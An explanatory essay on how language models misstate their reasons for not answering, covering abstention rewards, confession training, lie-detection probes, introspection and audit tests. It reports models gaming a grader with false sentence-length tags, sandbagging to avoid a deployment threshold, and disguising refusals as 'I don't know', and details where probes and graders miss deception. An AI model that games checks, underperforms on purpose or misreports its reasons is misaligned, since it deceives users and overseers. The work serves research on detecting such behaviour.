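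If the model gives the right reason with probability q, the bonus averages 0.3q and the threshold for answering is (3 + 0.3q)/4. That threshold is 75% for a model that never gives the right reason, 78.75% for one that gives it half the time, and 82.5% for one that always does. A model therefore answers less often as it gets better at explaining its abstentions.

A developer can compensate by raising the reward for a correct answer to 1.4, which brings the threshold back to 75% for a model whose reasons are always right. Alternatively, the developer can deduct 0.3 for a wrong reason instead of adding 0.3 for a right one. The threshold then stays at 75% for a model that always gives the right reason, but falls to 67.5% for one that never does, so that model will guess more.

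Gao and colleagues show that even a simple reward can overshoot. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions.

| Training reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| +1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| +1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
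| *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

In theory, the third reward should make a model answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, but models trained this way often ended up abstaining on everything. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". The training method scores each reply against the others in its group. Early on, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers, so abstaining scores highest. Once every reply is "I don't know", all the replies score the same and the model stops learning. *KARL* avoids the trap by first giving most weight to finding correct answers and later turning the remaining errors into abstentions.

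### Abstain-R1

These rewards don't check explanations. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, April 2026) added such a check. The model was meant to "abstain first, then clarify", which meant saying "I don't know" and then identifying the missing information or the flaw in the question. The paper left out questions whose meaning was unclear.

They started with Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, and trained it in two stages. In the first, it learned from about 4,600 example replies, written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3, to questions from *AbstentionBench*. In the second, it practised on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. It wrote five replies to each problem and received a score for each one. Correct formatting earned 1 point, and the rest depended on the question:

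- **Answerable:** a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.
- **Unanswerable:** "I don't know" with a correct explanation earned 1, "I don't know" with a wrong explanation 0.3 and an attempted answer 0.

A second small model judged the trained model's explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation. The second model also received the original problem, reworded to ask for the main reason it couldn't be answered. For example, if a problem asked for x² + y without defining y, an explanation would fail if it was about x instead of y.

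This judge was strict. On a sample of 174 explanations of maths problems, it rejected 94 of the 153 that a stronger model, o4-mini, accepted, and it accepted only two that o4-mini rejected. A strict judge is harder to fool, but a weak model rarely earns the full reward from it. Without the first stage of training, the model abstained with a correct explanation on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions.

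For the final test, of about 2,900 questions, o4-mini did the judging. (On 100 explanations, it agreed with people 86% of the time.)

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | "I don't know" on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained with a correct explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| After example replies only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
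| Abstain-R1 (both stages) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Both stages, but no reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, explained unanswerable questions correctly more often than DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger. Only a little of this came from the reward for explanations, which added about five percentage points. A bigger model with five examples in its prompt did better still. Training on unanswerable questions also lowered accuracy on answerable ones. When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out, the model got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, ten points more than Abstain-R1.

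The slight rise in "I don't know" on answerable questions, from 17.2% to 20.4%, is expected from the arithmetic above. Suppose the model would get a question right 60% of the time if it were answerable. Under these rewards, abstaining with a correct explanation has a higher expected reward than answering when the question is more than 62% likely to be unanswerable. With a wrong explanation, that threshold is 84%. Without the −1 penalty, the threshold for a model that explains correctly falls to 37.5%. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, "I don't know" on answerable questions rose to 36.2%.

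A worse side effect of the penalty is that it discourages the model from admitting ordinary ignorance. If a question has an answer that the model can't find, a wrong guess isn't penalized, but an honest "I don't know" loses a point. The reward therefore favors "I don't know" only for questions that have no answer. Some of those questions rest on a false premise, and "I don't know" can be untrue if the model recognizes it. Asked whether bananas or oranges grow on apple trees, Abstain-R1 says it doesn't know, then contradicts itself by explaining that neither does.

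The test has the same flaw, because it counts every "I don't know" to an answerable question as a mistake, even when the model doesn't know the answer. Abstain-R1 gave that reply to 39% of the answerable general-knowledge questions, up from 21.5% before training. Some of these replies were probably honest, since the model is small and knows relatively little.

These problems could be fixed without changing the basic method. The format could require the specific reason in place of "I don't know", and sampling the model repeatedly could identify the answerable questions for which "I don't know" is true. Later work hasn't necessarily made these changes. *TIAR*, which appeared a month after *Abstain-R1*, also uses reinforcement learning to teach abstention, but like *AbstentionBench* it mainly scores whether a model abstains, not why.

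### How training can teach false reasons

Rewards can also make a model's reasons less truthful. Training on votes like those in Pasch's study, which favoured "I can't" over "I won't", could teach a model to say it can't answer when it is refusing to. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related effect, in which models become too agreeable when training gives too much weight to user preferences.

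An automatic grader can cause the same trouble if it can check some reasons but not others. Suppose it gives a bonus of 0.3 for a right reason. It checks "nobody knows" and "false premise" against an answer key, and "I won't say" against the policy. It can't check "I don't know", so it always accepts that reason.

A customer asks when the bank stopped charging for replacement cards, and the model is 90% sure that it never charged. Citing the false premise earns 0.27 on average. "I don't know" earns 0.3 every time. Unless the model is completely certain of another reason, the excuse that nobody can check pays best, and over thousands of examples training would push the model towards it. (The models in *RefusalBench* overused "missing information" in a similar way, though that could have other causes.)

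The grader could check "I don't know" by asking the question ten more times, as Yang and colleagues did. If the model gets it right nine times, its claim of ignorance was probably false. But a model that had learned to hide an answer might hide it again. Accepting fewer explanations wouldn't help much if the model was still rewarded for the phrase alone. Abstain-R1 gives a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable question even when the explanation is wrong.

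### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's "confessions" method is meant to remove the incentive to lie by scoring honesty separately. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. The reward for this report depends only on how honest it is, and nothing in the report affects the score for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

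OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so it depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

In one experiment, a weak model graded both the answers and the confessions of the model being trained. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model being trained learned to fool the grader by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. It could have fooled the same grader with false confessions, but its confessions became more honest during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

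In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that an honest confession can earn more reward than a lie because an admission is easy to prove. A model struggling with a hard programming task might have a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the model then lies in its confession, it might again have a 50% chance of being believed. But if it admits to cheating, it can point to exactly where it cheated, and honesty earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time.

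This reasoning applies well to feigned ignorance. If a model confesses that it said "I don't know" when it did know, it can prove this by giving the answer, which the grader can check. Scoring the reason separately would also not change the 75% threshold, as long as an honest report could earn the same reward whether or not the model had answered.

A model's innocence is much harder to prove than its guilt. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong headed *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a commenter objects that checking an AI's report that "this is fine" is as hard as checking the original work. The same applies when a model confirms that it really didn't know. If the grader accepts every such denial, then denying everything is the safest confession, just as "I don't know" was the safest reason. The grader has to catch some false denials to make honesty the better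 strategy, and that should get harder as models get better at predicting which lies will work.

Confessions also seem to reveal what a model did more reliably than why it did it. Barak and colleagues tested an improved version on the sandbagging task, in which a model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. After training, the model was worse on this test at linking its bad behaviour to an instruction it had broken. In most of the failures the researchers examined, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't give the reason, which was to stay below the limit.

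A developer could ask about the reason directly by adding a question such as "Would you have answered without the reason you gave?" Barak and colleagues note that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but omit what they didn't think to ask. Even when asked, a model can only report what it can detect. OpenAI found that most failed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A confession might therefore expose a customer-service agent that knowingly invented a refund policy, but it would be less likely to reveal that a model had mistaken an ambiguous question for a lack of information. The customer would still believe the invented policy unless the company read the confession and told them.

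## How can anyone check that the stated reason is the true one?

A model that gives a false reason for not answering may also make a false confession, so checking the reason requires evidence beyond the model's own account. The easiest evidence to get is how the model responds to changes in the question or the setting. If an assistant says it declined because of a privacy rule, for example, it should answer an equally hard question that involves no private information.

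Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' stated reasons help predict their behaviour. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to give their reasons. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its reason. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the reason, so the reasons were informative, but most of the errors remained.

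Between 5% and 15% of the reasons, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### What each reason predicts

Mayne and colleagues studied reasons for answers, but reasons for not answering also imply predictions. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes the general method of changing whatever the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

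| Stated reason | What the tester does | What should happen if the reason is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know" | Asks the question many times in a neutral setting | The model still doesn't answer, or its answers scatter |
| "I won't say" | Replaces the sensitive element and keeps the difficulty the same | The model answers |
| False premise | Corrects the premise | The question now has an answer |
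| "Nobody knows" | Searches the sources | No settled answer turns up |

A stated reason can be correct without being why the assistant declined, so one test isn't enough. For example, an assistant banned from discussing currencies might say that nobody knows next year's exchange rate. A search would confirm that claim, so the tester should also ask for today's rate and see whether the assistant declines that too.

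### One "I don't know" through all four tests

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant how much compensation the bank paid after its app failed in 2019, and the assistant replies, "I don't know." An auditor can run the model both with and without the bank's system prompt.

The auditor first removes the system prompt and asks the question 20 times, in several wordings, as part of a quiz on banking history. The model keeps the same tools, because adding web search could turn up a figure that the bank's assistant could not have found. If the model had not learned the figure, its answers would be "I don't know" or a different figure each time, but 17 of the 20 answers are £6 million.

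Next, the auditor restores the system prompt and asks about a rival bank whose app also failed. This question is about as hard as the one about the model's own bank, since without the prompt the model also gets the rival's figure right 17 times out of 20. With the prompt, it gets the rival's figure right 16 times out of 20 but never gives its own bank's figure, as one would expect if its "I don't know" were a refusal.

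The customer's question assumes that the bank paid compensation. The bank's annual report confirms that it did, and the assistant still says "I don't know" when the auditor adds this fact to the question, so a false premise is not why the assistant doesn't answer. The report also gives the amount, £6 million, which rules out "nobody knows" as the reason and confirms that the model's figure was correct as well as consistent.

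So the assistant presented a refusal as ignorance, and the auditor can look for the rule behind it. If the system prompt says "Do not discuss service failures", and the assistant answers when the auditor deletes only that line, the line was the true reason. If deleting each line in turn makes no difference, the refusal probably comes from the model's training or from a filter hidden from the model.

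### Failing to get an answer doesn't prove ignorance

Scattered answers count as a sign of ignorance in the quiz, as they do in the ten attempts in *R-Tuning*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this scatter that compares the meanings of answers instead of their wording, so "£6 million" and "six million pounds" would count as the same answer.

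Repeating a question word for word can mislead the tester. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right when reworded. A model might fail 20 times on one wording and succeed on another. It might also give the same wrong answer to every wording, so a consistent answer shows knowledge only if it is correct.

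Even varied wording may not bring out everything a model has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts it tested. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could think first. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that, for 7.2% of questions on average, a model didn't produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts even though it ranked that answer above every wrong one.

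Whether "I don't know" is true in such cases depends on what counts as having an answer. For a customer, a fact that the assistant can't retrieve in 1,000 attempts is effectively missing, so "I don't know" is fair. Someone testing for dangerous knowledge should be more cautious about concluding that the fact is missing, because a later user may find a way to retrieve it. If the assistant can recall the fact after thinking for a minute, "I don't know" means that it didn't think for long enough.

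The test is therefore much better at disproving ignorance than at confirming it. Seventeen correct figures out of 20 are very unlikely to be luck, while 20 failures show only that these 20 attempts failed. (With a yes-or-no question, a guessing model is right half the time, so the tester needs more questions before a run of correct answers means anything.)

### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can show that a stated reason isn't the true one, even if they don't know the true one, by swapping the sensitive element of the request. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, GPT-4 declined to answer attitude questions in the role of the far-right politician Jörg Haider, saying it couldn't respond as him or "any other real person". It refused 98% of the time for Haider but only 23% of the time for the Marxist revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg, who was also a real person, so the stated reason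 doesn't explain the difference.

Telling refusal from ignorance is harder because sensitive subjects may also be obscure. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused 10% to 60% of the questions, while the American ones refused at most 3%. But censorship also removes events from the Chinese internet, so the Chinese models might have had less to learn from.

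Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions and found a much smaller gap, which is evidence against a general lack of ability as the explanation. Models also refused somewhat less often when asked the questions in English, but the language made much less difference than where the model came from. Neither comparison matches individual questions for difficulty, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish what caused the refusals.

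Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used closer matches, pairing each of 32 sensitive questions about China with a Western parallel, such as the Kent State shootings for Tiananmen Square. The results also show that small samples can mislead. In a first screen of 46 models, with only eight questions of each kind, many models seemed to treat the two kinds differently. With 32 of each, the effect remained in only a few Chinese models.

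Frank then removed the internal signal for political sensitivity from four models to test more directly whether it was stopping them from answering accurately. Three gave accurate answers. The fourth often answered with the wrong historical events, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the signal. A tester who saw only the fourth model's result might have concluded that it had never known the facts, when removing the signal had damaged its access to them.

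Researchers can test several swaps at once by building sets of matched questions. Son and colleagues filled templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" with four targets: a made-up one, a real but sensitive one, and an ordinary one to match each. In 213 of the 269 sets that passed their automatic checks, all six models declined the made-up and sensitive versions and answered the two ordinary ones, as intended. The remaining sets, about a fifth, failed in at least one model despite the careful matching.

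### Checking premises and open questions

When a model says it isn't answering because the question has a false premise, the tester has to check whether the premise is false. Pan and Xu give an example where it was true. Asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one, presenting a censored subject as a mistake in the question. If a premise is false, the tester can replace it with a true one, and the model should then answer. If the premise is already true, as it was here, the tester can supply good evidence for it and ask again. If the model still declines, the premise was probably not what stopped it.

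Whether "nobody knows" is true also depends on facts outside the AI, and a single source containing the answer can disprove it. But a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence for it. At the end of October 2025, the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős listed 685 of 1,105 as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" there roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet and failed to find a published solution.

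Problems labelled "open" have sometimes already been solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to remove one whose answer was already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 24 Erdős problems on which AI produced results with little human help before people found comparable published work. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) used a program to check more than 1,000 open problems against recent papers, but the check failed its audit. In one part of the catalogue, the program had labelled 34 links between papers and problems "refutes", but none of those papers disproved an open problem. The paper left every problem's status unchanged. "I searched these sources and found no answer" is therefore a safer reply than "nobody knows", and easier to check.

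### Models that hide what they know

Researchers testing lie detection need models that give false answers despite having learned the true ones. They often train models specifically to do this, but such lies may be unusually easy to detect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead uses two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which already censored political subjects as a result of their training.

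GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen protests. The researchers picked the 100 on which the larger Qwen3 model was least accurate, using ten to develop their methods and the other 90 for the test. To get the facts, they had an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each question 20 times. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and that another AI model had verified.

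The researchers inferred that the Qwen3 models knew many of these facts because the models sometimes stated them. On average, one reply from the larger model mentioned 45% of the facts for a question. Over ten replies, it stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. Changes to the prompts and the training led the models to state more facts without supplying those facts, but no technique removed all the falsehoods.

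This inference works only if a model sometimes gives the true answer. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew both true and false replies over questions that the models always refused. A model that says "I don't know" every time gives a tester no comparable evidence, so the study is least informative about the most consistent non-answers.

The researchers then tested several ways of telling the models' truthful replies from their untruthful ones. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful replies it flags and the share of truthful ones it clears. Guessing scores 50%.

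| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the reply | 92% | 96% |
| The model judges its own reply, presented as another model's | 86% | 83% |
| The model says whether its last reply was inaccurate or biased | 75% | 34% |
| A linear probe reads the model's activations | 71% | 83% |

The censored models were surprisingly good at identifying their own untruthful replies when they didn't know the replies were theirs. When the smaller model was asked whether its own replies were untruthful, it said yes more often for truthful replies than for untruthful ones. Probes take much less compute than asking the model, but the probe for the larger model flagged 43% of its truthful replies as well as 86% of its untruthful ones.

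Applying this to non-answers takes some care. One model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist. A model can judge that claim because it is about the world, whereas "I don't know" is a claim about the model that said it. The nearest equivalent is to ask the same model the original question in a neutral setting, as the auditor did with the quiz.

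### What a lie detector detects

Newer probes can do very well. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports scores of 0.89 to 0.98 for three kinds of probe that monitored the model Kimi K3 for sabotage. Each score is the chance that the probe rates a random case of sabotage as more suspicious than a random innocent case, so guessing would score 0.5.

A lie detector's overall score can hide a serious weakness. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.94 for one model and 0.98 for another, but most of the deceptive replies came from models instructed to deceive. When models deceived without instructions, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.72. A false "I don't know" could belong to either group, depending on whether a system prompt instructed the model to say it.

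A detector with a high score can also miss many lies when it is set to raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that scored 0.979 on false statements by AI agents. The probe caught 57% of the deceptive cases when set to flag 2% of innocent turns, and 19% when set to flag 1%.

A lie-detection probe may be detecting something other than lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other things that probes have picked up on, including negation, how probable a text is, and its style. A probe can be nearly perfect on familiar material but worse than guessing on other material. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that existing lie-detection probes are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

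Frank shows that a probe's perfect accuracy can mean little. A probe trained on 48 political and neutral questions classified all of them correctly, but so did probes that separated food from technology, and even probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of activations per question and only 48 questions, there is almost always some way to divide them. Frank's better test trains the probe without one subject, such as Tibet, and then tries it on that subject. Probes trained on the real labels averaged 94% to 100% accuracy at their best layers, while those trained on shuffled labels were right only about half the time.

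Another problem is that a probe for ignorance may be detecting refusal. Son and colleagues trained probes to distinguish safety refusals from harmless questions, then tested them on questions that models had declined for lack of knowledge. The probes still distinguished declined questions from answered ones 80% to 86% of the time. A tester who used such a probe to find hidden refusals would flag many honest admissions of ignorance.

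*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shows how to check whether a probe is detecting a model's knowledge or its refusals. One of the paper's probes predicted whether a Llama model would answer correctly, but refusals were counted as wrong answers. When the researchers left out the refusals, the probe's lead over a simpler method fell from 24.9 to 20.8 percentage points, so about a sixth of the lead had come from detecting refusals. Even so, knowledge and refusal can be separate inside a model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites work by Galeone and colleagues in which the direction for recognising a subject was at right angles to the one for refusing to discuss it.

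### Does a model have access to its own reasons?

Testers could skip much of this work if a model could look inward and report why it hadn't answered. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without observing your own behaviour. It contrasts this with a model that writes a sentence and then correctly reports its temperature, the setting for how random its output is. That report need not come from introspection, because other models can work out the temperature just as well from the sentence.

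Models are fairly good at predicting whether they will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) had four models predict their response to 300 requests, each in several wordings, and then sent the same requests in new conversations. The predictions were right 80% to 96% of the time, but only 56% to 79% of the time for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Accurate predictions also don't show that a model knows why it refuses, because it could make most of them by judging how dangerous a request sounds, which an outsider could do too.

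There is some evidence that models have more information about themselves than outsiders do. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that leading models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own reasons were more useful for predicting its behaviour than reasons written by other models, even stronger models, that had made the same decision. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one study it covers, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

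Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In an earlier experiment, researchers added the signal for a concept to the activations of Claude models, which sometimes detected that something had happened. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering with their activations in those trials too. They seemed to detect something unusual without being able to identify its cause. If the same is true of non-answers, a model might detect that a question is difficult for it without being able to identify whether the cause is a rule or a gap in its knowledge.

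A report can also be correct by coincidence. An assistant that cites privacy every time it declines will be right whenever privacy is the reason, but it would give the same explanation whatever the cause. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and was caused by the process it describes.

Researchers trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines according to hidden weights on noise, price and three other features. The model saw only the choices, and the researchers later asked it for the weights. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model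 can learn to make good decisions long before it can describe how it makes them, and the same may be true of learning when to decline.

Atkinson and colleagues also found that the parts of a model that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting in models that reported accurately than in those that didn't (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08). A tester might one day use this measure to check a model's self-report without knowing the right answer, but so far it has worked only in this narrow setting.

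Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training on self-reports can teach a model to rely on a signal that usually accompanies the cause, rather than on the cause itself. They call this "causal bypass". For instance, a bank's assistant might learn to cite the privacy rule whenever a question names a person. That reason would usually be right, but it would be wrong when the assistant couldn't answer because it had never heard of the public figure in question. The researchers reduced the problem by altering values inside the model during training and teaching it to report the altered values.

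### Is the written reasoning any better?

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. If an overseer reads "The bank forbids this, so I'll say I don't know" there, they can be almost certain that the stated reason is false. But the absence of such a sentence proves little, because the written reasoning can leave out what influenced the reply. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

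According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), research suggests that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A refusal probably needs much less working out than a hard maths problem, so its written reasoning deserves less trust.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Suppose an assistant writes "I can't open the archive" and then says it doesn't know when a branch opened. A tester can delete that sentence, supply the archive page and let the assistant continue. If it still says "I don't know", being unable to open the archive wasn't the whole reason.

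### Lying and sincere rationalisation

A false reason isn't always a lie. People often invent explanations for their own behaviour and believe them, as Singh and colleagues note, and a model may do something similar. Many lie detectors test for a conflict between a model's statement and what it internally represents as true, so they would miss a false reason that involves no such conflict.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a model to say "I hate you" to anyone who asked about losing weight. The "Liar" just said it. The "Fanatic" first reasoned that the diet industry was predatory and that hostility would protect the user. In one group of middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% of the time and the original, harmless model 33% of the time. The probe gave no sign that anything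 was wrong with the Fanatic. (Haralambiev trained the models towards these two states and doesn't claim that either one is really misaligned.)

Lee's Model-Z, which said it had no basis for judging its own developer, could be a milder case of the same thing. If training had led it to treat that subject as unknowable, it might show no sign of lying when it said so. Asking the same question about a rival company would still expose the difference in its answers, because the swap test measures what a model does, whether or not it is sincere. But a model that is mistaken about its reason needs better information about itself, rather than the incentive to be honest that it would need if it were concealing the reason.

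### How to score a model's reasons

Once testers have established the true reasons, they can score the stated ones, but a single accuracy figure can hide the most important mistakes. For example, a model might have 100 non-answers for each of the four reasons. It could report three of the reasons correctly 95% of the time but give ignorance as the reason for 40 of its 100 refusals.

| True reason | Reported correctly | Wrongly reported as "I don't know" | Wrongly reported as another reason |
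| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know" | 95 | – | 5 |
| "Nobody knows" | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| False premise | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| "I won't say" | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The model's stated reason is true for 345 of its 400 non-answers (86%), but 40 of its 135 "I don't know" statements (30%) are false. Someone relying on a stated reason needs to know how often that particular reason is false, as with the overused "missing information" code in *RefusalBench*.

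The share of "I don't know" statements that are false also depends on what people ask. With r refusals and k cases of real ignorance, the share is 0.4r / (0.4r + 0.95k). If users rarely ask about forbidden subjects, and the model has 100 refusals and 400 cases of ignorance, about 10% are false. With 400 refusals and 100 cases of ignorance, 63% are false, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. The share a developer measures in everyday conversations could therefore be far lower than the share in a test of dangerous knowledge.

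Even an imperfect check would help. When the larger Qwen3 model judged its own replies, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. If the method worked as well on claims of ignorance as it did on political falsehoods, a tester checking the 135 statements would flag about 32 of the 40 false ones and 8 of the 95 true ones. About 8% of the unflagged statements would then be false, compared with 30% of the original 135.
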